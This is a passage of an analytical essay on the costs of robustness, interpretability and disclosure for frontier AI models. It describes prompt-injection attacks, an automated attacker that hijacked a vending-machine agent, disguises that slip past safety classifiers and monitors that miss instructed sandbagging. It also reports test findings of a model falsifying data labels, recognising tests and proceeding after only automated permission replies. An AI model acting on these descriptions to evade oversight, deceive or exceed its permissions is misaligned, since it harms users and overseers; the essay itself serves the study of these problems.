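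Achiam is right that a standard should not assume that the reasoning text will remain informative. But current activation monitors are not reliable enough to replace it, and restricting architecture seems to sacrifice little at present. A standard could require a minimum level of monitorability and let developers meet it with text, activations or both. It could also cap depth until the alternatives to text have proved reliable in tests where the true reasoning is known.

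## Whether robustness grows with scale, and what it costs

OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, but also much harder to attack. Resistance to attack matters more as agents take on more work, because a coding agent reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers, any of which may contain instructions meant to hijack it. If models became robust just by getting larger, developers would not have to make robustness a design requirement. Early research on image classifiers suggested that making a model robust might unavoidably make it less accurate.

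### A proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had recognised. Adversarial training reduces this weakness. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the small change that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights on the altered example. The objective is to minimise the average of

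max L(x + c, y)

where x is the input, y its correct label, and the maximum is over every change c that the attacker may make.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the effect of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary classifier labelled 92.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, but none under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attacks of the same strength to 41.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 79.6%.

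To explain this, they constructed a toy problem. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and one reliable feature that equals y with probability p, say 0.95. There are also n weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one weak feature is nearly useless. But their average has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average and largely ignore the reliable feature.

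Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to 0.06. This moves the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 (for a label of +1), and their average is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't reverse the reliable feature, which would have to move by more than 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has, against this attacker, a robust accuracy of at most

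δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%.

The limit follows from counting errors in 1,000 examples. The reliable feature is wrong in about 50 of them. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make only ten mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 40 of those 50. When the attacker reverses the weak features, each of the other 950 examples looks like one of the 50 in which the two kinds of feature conflict. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, but they are now wrong, so it gets at most 20% of the 950 right, or 190. It also fails on the original 50, where both kinds of feature now point the wrong way.

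Accepting slightly lower standard accuracy allows much higher robust accuracy. At 96% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% on both. More training data doesn't remove this tradeoff, because it is a property of the data distribution.

### Whether real classes are far enough apart

The proof assumes that the two classes overlap, so that an attacked example can look just like a genuine example of the other class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that classes of real images do not overlap in this way. If any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can measure the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and choose the closest class. An example starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r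 from the others. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the difference at the pixel where they differ most. Apart from a few duplicated or noisy images, the distance between images with different labels was at least three times the usual attack size. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists for these datasets.

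This is weaker evidence about new images than it appears, because a finite sample from the toy problem would pass the same test even though the trade-off is provable there. With 10,000 weak features, two examples will almost certainly differ by more than 1 in at least one feature, while the attack is only 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish the result for the whole distribution. People recognise slightly altered photographs without difficulty, which is a better reason to doubt that the trade-off is inevitable. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people also score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

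Whichever side is right about what is possible, the training methods of the time fell well short of it. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this kind of gap. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one method's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters a lot. At least part of the trade-off therefore came from too little data and inadequate methods, and larger training runs might reduce it.

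### Two kinds of attack on language models

People who attack language models mostly use words rather than tiny numerical changes. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get help the model should refuse. A prompt injection is text meant to replace the instructions the model is supposed to follow. It is direct if the user writes it and indirect if it is hidden in something the model reads, such as an email.

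The toy problem loosely suggests that indirect injection should be the easier of these to resist without losing something else, because the model can rely on a very reliable feature, where the text came from. An instruction in a stranger's web page has no authority, however convincing it sounds. The bound stops mattering as p approaches 1. With p = 0.999 and δ = 0.01, it exceeds 100%. A model that keeps track of sources should therefore be able to resist injections and still do its work.

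Jailbreaks are different because harmful and harmless requests overlap. A student and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin in the same words, so a developer who wants fewer dangerous answers may have to accept more refusals of harmless requests.

### Model size and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied two families of models, with sizes from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tasks were classification problems, such as recognising spam, and most attacks added a short string of tokens chosen by an algorithm.

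Increasing size alone did not reliably make the models more robust. When they classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the models had to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

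Adversarial training was much more effective. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each example takes more computation. Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image experiments.

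To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. The relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, which means that

A = c × D^s

where A is the attacker's compute, D is the compute spent on adversarial training, and c and s are constants for a given model. On the spam task, s was below 1 at every model size. If s were 0.5, for instance, a defender who quadrupled D would force the attacker only to double A. Attackers therefore gain more from added compute as long as the model stays the same size. Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour, and if that continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

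This projection extends a trend from fairly small classifiers to models far larger than any in the study, and it compares rates of growth rather than total compute. In one spam experiment, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute cut an attack's success rate from 50% to below 10%, so resistance to a known attack on a narrow task takes almost no extra compute. Resistance to unfamiliar attacks is harder to obtain. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker put the adversarial string near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, but models of every size failed when it came at the beginning.

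### Reasoning for longer

Adversarial training requires a developer to guess which attacks to train on. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried a method that avoids this. They had two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer, without training them on the attacks or warning them.

On tasks where the right behaviour is unambiguous, attacks generally succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. In one such test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker supplied text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. The extra compute used for longer reasoning also improves performance on ordinary tasks.

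The benefit of more reasoning did not extend to requests for harmful information, where the attacker often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly violating the policy. This fits the distinction between injections and jailbreaks, since reasoning can't settle what the rules leave unclear. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example because adversarial training has made attacks more familiar to it. Extra reasoning therefore complements adversarial training more than it replaces it.

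The reasoning also has to stay hidden from the attacker. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But if attackers could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, probably because a longer text has more places where something the attacker wants can appear. Hiding the reasoning conflicts with transparency towards users, though a developer can still let its own monitors read it.

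### Training against an automated attacker

Human testers can't write enough attacks to train a frontier model thoroughly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to write them. The researchers start with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and choose one place where a stranger's text could plausibly appear. They give the attacking model a goal, such as making the defending model leak private data. The attacker writes a text, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When the attacker submits a final version, a checking program gives it no reward if it broke the rules, for instance by changing something that a real attacker could not reach.

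The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker if the attack succeeds, and the defender if it resists and still finishes its task. The defender has to finish the task because a model that did nothing would be very hard to hijack. As the defender learns to resist one type of attack, the attacker has to find another. In smaller experiments, defenders trained this way became more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. An attacker that faced only one defender tended to settle on a few types of attack, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many defenders.

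In scenarios not used in its training, GPT-Red successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). After practising in a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

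OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, and failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It resisted fewer of the attacks that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately kept out of training, which included the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks and all agentic coding tasks. It still resisted more than half of these, and 89% in the best case. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks in the chat. A model's failure rate therefore means little without a description of the attacks used to measure it.

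### Astra's results

Astra continues this approach. In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times less common. Resistance to direct injection reached 99.99%. Astra also did better than earlier models in jailbreak tests, which OpenAI ran without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

OpenAI used a held-out attacker, which had not generated any training data, to check that Astra had not just memorised its attackers' habits. This attacker wrote half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests. The attackers in the longer, multi-turn jailbreak tests were also held out. OpenAI does not report the same precaution for the 99.79% figure, which comes from automated evaluations based on GPT-Red, so that figure may partly reflect familiarity with this kind of attacker.

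A low failure rate per attempt can also hide a high one for a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^m

With q = 0.0021, this gives 3% for 15 attempts and 88% for 1,000. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker can learn from failures, which raises the risk, while every attempt may fail on some tasks. But the 88% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can send a thousand emails to an agent's inbox at little expense.

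Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, provided outside evidence using 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools and operate computers. The attacks had harmful aims such as stealing or destroying data. Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement therefore extends beyond OpenAI's own attacker, but it is about threefold here rather than eighteenfold. Part of the difference between those two figures comes from how each test counts success. An 8.5% success rate is still a serious problem for an agent with access to a company's files or bank account.

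In both tests, OpenAI compares Astra only with its own earlier models, so the results don't show how Astra ranks against other companies' frontier models. Anthropic has published tests of its main jailbreak defence, but the results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because the attackers, goals and definition of success are different. A fair ranking would require one outside group to attack every model with the same number of attempts and the same access.

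### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has also added robustness outside the main model with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read a conversation and block dangerous content. Researchers train them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, the constitution, which in Anthropic's tests covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main model's weights don't change, so the drawbacks are almost entirely extra computation and mistaken refusals.

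The first version, tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The two classifiers added 23.7% to the compute for running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get past this system by disguising a request or an answer so that neither looked dangerous alone. The researchers replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads the output together with the input. The new classifier was harder to get past but took about 50% more compute.

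They then made it cheaper by running two classifiers in sequence. A small one reads everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger one. If the small classifier costs c₁ per conversation, the large one c₂, and a share f of conversations goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the large one for a second check. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what it would take to run the large classifier every time. With newer models and other engineering improvements, the system needed 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier. A false alarm at the first stage doesn't bother the user, because it only leads to the second check.

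In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the main model's activations, which takes almost no extra compute. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier because the two tend to detect different things. The two-stage system uses a fortieth of the single classifier's compute.

| Design | Compute relative to first design | Rough overhead | Serious flaws found per million attack queries |
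|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 1 | 24% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 1.5 | 36% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.28 | 7% | 8.8 |
| Two stages with probes | 0.04 | 1% | lowest of the four |

The overheads after the first row are estimates that apply Cunningham and colleagues' ratios to the original 23.7%. They could be off, because the experiments used different classifiers and protected different models, but an overhead of around 1% would still be small. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, moving from 0.38% to 0.05% would reduce daily interruptions from 380,000 to 50,000.

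The evidence that robustness improved along the way is less certain. Testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 queries against the first design and two in 226,000 against the single classifier. At the first design's rate, 226,000 queries would have exposed about four flaws, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The evidence for the final version is better. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the bounty programme did break the two-classifier version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

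Evading the classifiers can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of this kind to difficult science questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers might find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### What robust training costs

Anthropic's classifiers have low overhead, but they cover a narrow range of topics. OpenAI's adversarial training covers a much wider range of tasks, and developing the attacker took much more compute. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. They don't say what share of total training compute this is. If it were a fifth, training an attacker of this size for each new model would give an overhead factor of 1.2, or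 a delay of about 41 days when training compute grows fivefold a year. If it were half, the factor would be 1.5 and the delay about three months.

OpenAI can spread this overhead over several models, since the same attacker can help train all of them, and it doesn't have to train the attacker from scratch. But it plans to keep scaling the attackers. If a stronger model always needs a stronger attacker, the overhead will grow roughly in proportion to the model's own training compute instead of staying fixed. OpenAI's results don't yet show whether this will happen, or how much less robust GPT-5.6 would have been if the attacker had received a tenth of the training.

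OpenAI reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. It found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests and gave fewer needless warnings than earlier models, while answering harmful requests more safely. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high risk. This is sensible when harmful and harmless requests look the same, because information about the user can help separate them. It also means that wrongly flagged users will get more refusals.

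These comparisons don't isolate the effect of robust training, because Astra is also a more capable model with many other changes. A robust model could improve on its predecessor and still be worse than it would have been without adversarial training. OpenAI could measure that loss by training two otherwise identical models, one with GPT-Red's attacks and one with the same compute used for ordinary tasks. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the evidence shows that robustness and capability can improve together, but it doesn't rule out some loss of capability from adversarial training. However, the published results for language models show no obvious counterpart to the large losses seen in image classifiers.

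### Whether robust models are easier to interpret

Robustness had an unexpected benefit in image models. Tsipras and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affected a classifier's loss. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed the edges and shapes that a person would notice. When the researchers altered a photograph enough to change a robust network's answer, the image often began to look like the new class to people as well.

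The toy problem offers an explanation. The ordinary classifier combines 10,000 weak features. Adversarial training gives each of these a weight of zero, so the classifier depends on the one feature a person could easily check. In this case, the robust model is both easier to interpret and less accurate because it uses less of the available information.

These pictures show what a network is sensitive to, but not how it computes its answer. The result also may not transfer to language models. People don't notice tiny changes to pixels, so training a network to ignore them makes its vision more like ours, whereas training a model to ignore instructions in a stranger's email teaches it a rule about authority, which it could learn without its internal concepts becoming any clearer.

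Evidence from language models is mixed on whether greater robustness comes with more informative reasoning. In several of the examples that Wallace and colleagues publish, GPT-5.6's reasoning includes a statement that a document contains a malicious instruction and that the model should ignore it, which gives a reader a usable reason for the model's behaviour. But Astra is both more resistant to attacks and harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so greater robustness doesn't guarantee more informative reasoning.

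Interpretability more clearly helps robustness. Anthropic's probes detect information about harmful content in the model's activations, and using that information strengthened the defence and reduced the compute it needed. Adversarial training might make such information easier or harder to detect. Researchers could help answer this question with the same matched pair of models that would reveal the loss of capability. They would compare how well probes worked on each model and how accurately explanations predicted the effects of changing its activations.

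## What disclosure to outsiders costs developers

Unlike explainability and robustness, which are technical problems, disclosure mostly concerns information the company already has, so it adds almost nothing to training compute. Developers worry that disclosure will help rivals and thieves, lead to lawsuits, and take up staff time with reports and audits. How much they lose depends on what they disclose and who receives it.

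### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

Some of this information describes how a developer made its model, including the sources of the training data, the amount of compute used and the architecture. Some describes how the model behaves, including test results, incidents where it did damage, and its reasoning text. The developer can also release the weights, which it can't take back afterwards. Anyone can then run the model, study its activations or train away its safeguards.

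Even a developer that releases a model's weights may keep most of the rest secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, but that project was publicly funded and had no commercial lead to protect. With only the weights, an outsider can test the model's behaviour in detail but can't easily find out whether its training data included the test questions.

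A developer can show an auditor far more than it shows the public. The auditor might read raw reasoning text, question the model with its filters off, or run probes on its activations, working on the developer's own computers so that the developer never has to hand over the weights. The auditor would then publish only a conclusion, such as "this agent memorises answers in fewer than one task in a thousand". Financial auditors similarly inspect accounts that shareholders never see. Rivals learn little from this, but the public has to trust the auditor's judgement.

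### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with sensitive uses and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit is usually "high-risk". Its provider must design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output, and must ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against manipulated inputs. People seriously affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems can also demand an explanation of what part the system played and what the decision's main elements were. These rules come closest to making explainability and robustness design requirements. Most of them do not apply yet, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own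 safety laws.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must also test it against attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act sets no minimum score for the attack tests and doesn't require developers to explain individual outputs.

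The two sets of duties can leave a gap. Suppose a small company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model that it rents over the internet. Under the high-risk rules, the company will have to make the tool's output interpretable, but it can't examine the model's activations. The frontier developer can examine them, but its duty is to supply documentation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law sets no standard for robustness or explanation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they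 have most of the expertise, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. The disclosures are also meant to give legislators better evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

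*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They will therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors are supposed to check. That order might work if the auditors help write the standards, but it also lets a company pick an auditor whose views on standards it already likes. The White House is considering whether to give the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

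| Rules | Explanation of outputs | Robustness | Reporting or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Yes | Yes, at an "appropriate" level | Yes |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Attack tests for the largest models, with no pass mark | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | No set standard | Yes |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No | No set standard | Yes |

None of these rules requires a developer to show how its network computes an answer. The documentation for general-purpose models covers the architecture and the training method, but an engineer can describe both without knowing why the model gave a particular answer. Older American credit law comes a little closer to requiring an explanation. A lender that refuses a loan must give the principal reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the credit limits, and can't just say that the applicant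 failed to reach a certain score. The lender therefore has to know which facts lowered the score. Finding them is feasible for a model with 23 inputs, like the credit models in Rudin's comparison, but much harder for one whose input is a ten-page letter.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers on what they disclose. For the third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, compute and energy, 30 cover the model itself and its tests, and 36 cover its use and effects. Each has a definition and an example of a sufficient answer. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and gathered the information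 themselves for six that didn't, including Anthropic. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14 each. Five of the scored companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five finished in the middle. Companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute, and how people used their models and with what effects. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Developers published many test results, but often without enough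 detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the decline. The 2025 edition included four companies for the first time, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average of the other nine would have been

(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49

so about half of the 17-point fall comes from the new companies. The researchers also made several indicators stricter. Part of the rise in 2024 had come from another change of method, since companies could for the first time submit information that they had not already published.

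Still, there is good evidence that some companies disclosed less. Seven of the nine companies that appear in both editions scored lower in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. A lack of know-how doesn't explain the change, because the company had already produced these figures.

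These scores are a year old and predate both SB 53 and the Commission's power to fine model developers, so they can't show whether those laws work. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But companies that were already more open may simply have been more willing to sign.

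A high score is also little evidence that a developer understands its model. None of the 100 indicators measures whether the developer can explain the model's answers, so a company could score 100 without being able to explain any of them. IBM's score of 95 does show that a large company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may reward openness, and its rivals have less reason to copy its models.

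### The costs developers cite

How much a developer loses to copying depends on what a rival could do with the information. If a developer publishes a method that halves the compute needed for a given capability, a rival that adopts it gains about five months at the current growth rate of training compute. That is a serious loss for a company that leads its domestic rivals by only a few months. A rival gains no comparable advantage from learning a developer's total compute or energy use, or the share of tasks on which its agent cheats.

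Security is a better reason to restrict information about defences. In its account of Astra's safety tests, OpenAI disclosed that the first layer of its production monitor caught almost no cases in which researchers had told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge. In a coding test where Astra was also told to evade detection, the monitor caught 2.1% of cases. An attacker can use this information, and a future model that reads it in training might too. But outsiders also learn that a lack of alerts from this monitor is weak evidence that a model is behaving well, which they could not have learned from being told only that OpenAI monitors its models. The harm comes mainly from details such as the monitor's instructions, which OpenAI could withhold while still publishing the detection rates.

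Security is a weaker objection to confidential access. If 2,000 employees can already see a company's sensitive files, giving 20 auditors access adds 1% to the number of people who might leak them. But auditors who work for several companies in turn could carry secrets between rivals, even unintentionally.

Legal exposure is the hardest of these costs to weigh. Copyright holders can use a list of training sources to work out whom to sue, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. SB 53 penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a cautious lawyer may prefer vague safety claims to precise ones that could turn out to be false. These costs are real for the company, but if it did break the law, disclosure only makes it pay for harm that someone else would otherwise have borne, so from society's point of view they are a poor argument for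 secrecy.

Staff time is the easiest cost to estimate. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate covers an early draft of the law and ordinary systems, so it doesn't apply to frontier models, which require much more compliance work but spread the cost over far more revenue.

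In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer that employed 50 people on reports and audits at $500,000 each would spend $25 million a year. That is 2.5% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. If the money would otherwise have bought compute, the developer would lose about six days of growth in compute. The same $25 million would be half the funding of a start-up that had raised $50 million. Wan and colleagues list the costs of transparency among the questions that research still has to answer.

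### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning text is the clearest case where disclosure to one audience may harm another. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from supervision pressure, and secondarily to prevent distillation.

Users who saw a model's raw reasoning would sometimes find it rude, confused or alarming, and complain. The company would then be tempted to train the model to write more pleasant reasoning. That training would make the reasoning less informative about what the model was doing, as happened when Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the public can therefore keep it informative for the people and programs that monitor the model.

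Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A rival sends the stronger model many questions, records what it writes and trains its own model to predict that text. Suppose each answer has 10 tokens and the reasoning before it has 2,000. From 10,000 questions, the rival collects 100,000 tokens if it sees only the answers, and about 20 million if it also sees the reasoning. The reasoning also shows how to reach the answer. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder but does not prevent it, since the rival can still train on the answers.

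Both motives favour hiding the text from users, so it's impossible to tell from OpenAI's product which mattered more, and Pachocki gave his account from inside the company, two years after the release. The motives differ more over outside testers. A tester who signs a confidentiality agreement is unlikely to distil the model and has no say in how OpenAI trains it. A tester whose reading of the text could block a release could still create some pressure, but much less than millions of customers would.

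The evaluation company Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, with readable chains of thought for two of them. It had no access to the chain of thought of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and this difference affected what it could conclude. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's evaluations at one high setting, and in 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Without the reasoning text, it would have had much less reason for caution. It also couldn't tell how often Sol had suspected a test, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

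Testers at the UK's AISI used raw reasoning in a similar way. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra often asked the user for permission before taking certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, the raw reasoning showed that Astra had recognized the replies as automated, although its actions alone could have been explained by a misunderstanding.

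Developers can also offer a summary, in which a model rewrites the reasoning for the reader. Summaries reveal less to rivals and spare users the odd phrasing, but they are only useful if they arrive. During AISI's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. AISI had intended to rely on summaries to monitor such evaluations. If 80% are missing at random, a single revealing passage has a 20% chance of reaching the reader, and the chance of seeing at least one of three such passages is

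1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The true figure could be lower if summaries tend to go missing in the same stretch of a task. The 80% is also the worst case AISI reported, through the interface it used, and ordinary users may get more summaries. The gap does not look deliberate, and fixing it would reveal no secrets beyond those OpenAI's summaries already reveal.

### Public evidence or confidential audit

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation group METR, criticizes current plans for auditors. Cotra argues that auditors can verify only precise claims, and that what companies currently say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to prove or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring that risk. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those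 tests. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists than inspectors, by forming hypotheses, testing them in many ways, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

Cotra expects several benefits from publication. Companies would learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is now socially and legally difficult to do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do, could help set standards. Everyone could also judge whether an evaluator's investigation was thorough or too friendly to the company, which they can't do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

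Supporters of confidential audit can point to evidence that should not be public, such as working attacks or unpatched weaknesses in other companies' software. Some tests also stop working once they are published, because the questions end up in training data. A company will probably also let an outsider see more if it knows the material will stay private. An auditor who has full access but publishes only a short report may therefore learn more than a scientist who can publish everything but sees only what the company has cleared.

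METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its investigators' prompts and code. Cotra concedes that perfect transparency isn't possible, but says a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as its authors can. That seems slightly too generous, since a reader who can't rerun the analysis still has to trust METR's choice of what to analyse.

The two positions mostly concern different material, so they conflict less than they appear to. An auditor can keep weights, attacks and unused test questions secret while publishing what it tested, how many runs it made, how many failed, and what access the company refused. Disclosing refused access does the developer very little harm and is often the most informative part. OpenAI revealed no secrets when it reported that Apollo had only two days with visible reasoning, and this detail helps readers judge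 how much weight to give Apollo's results.

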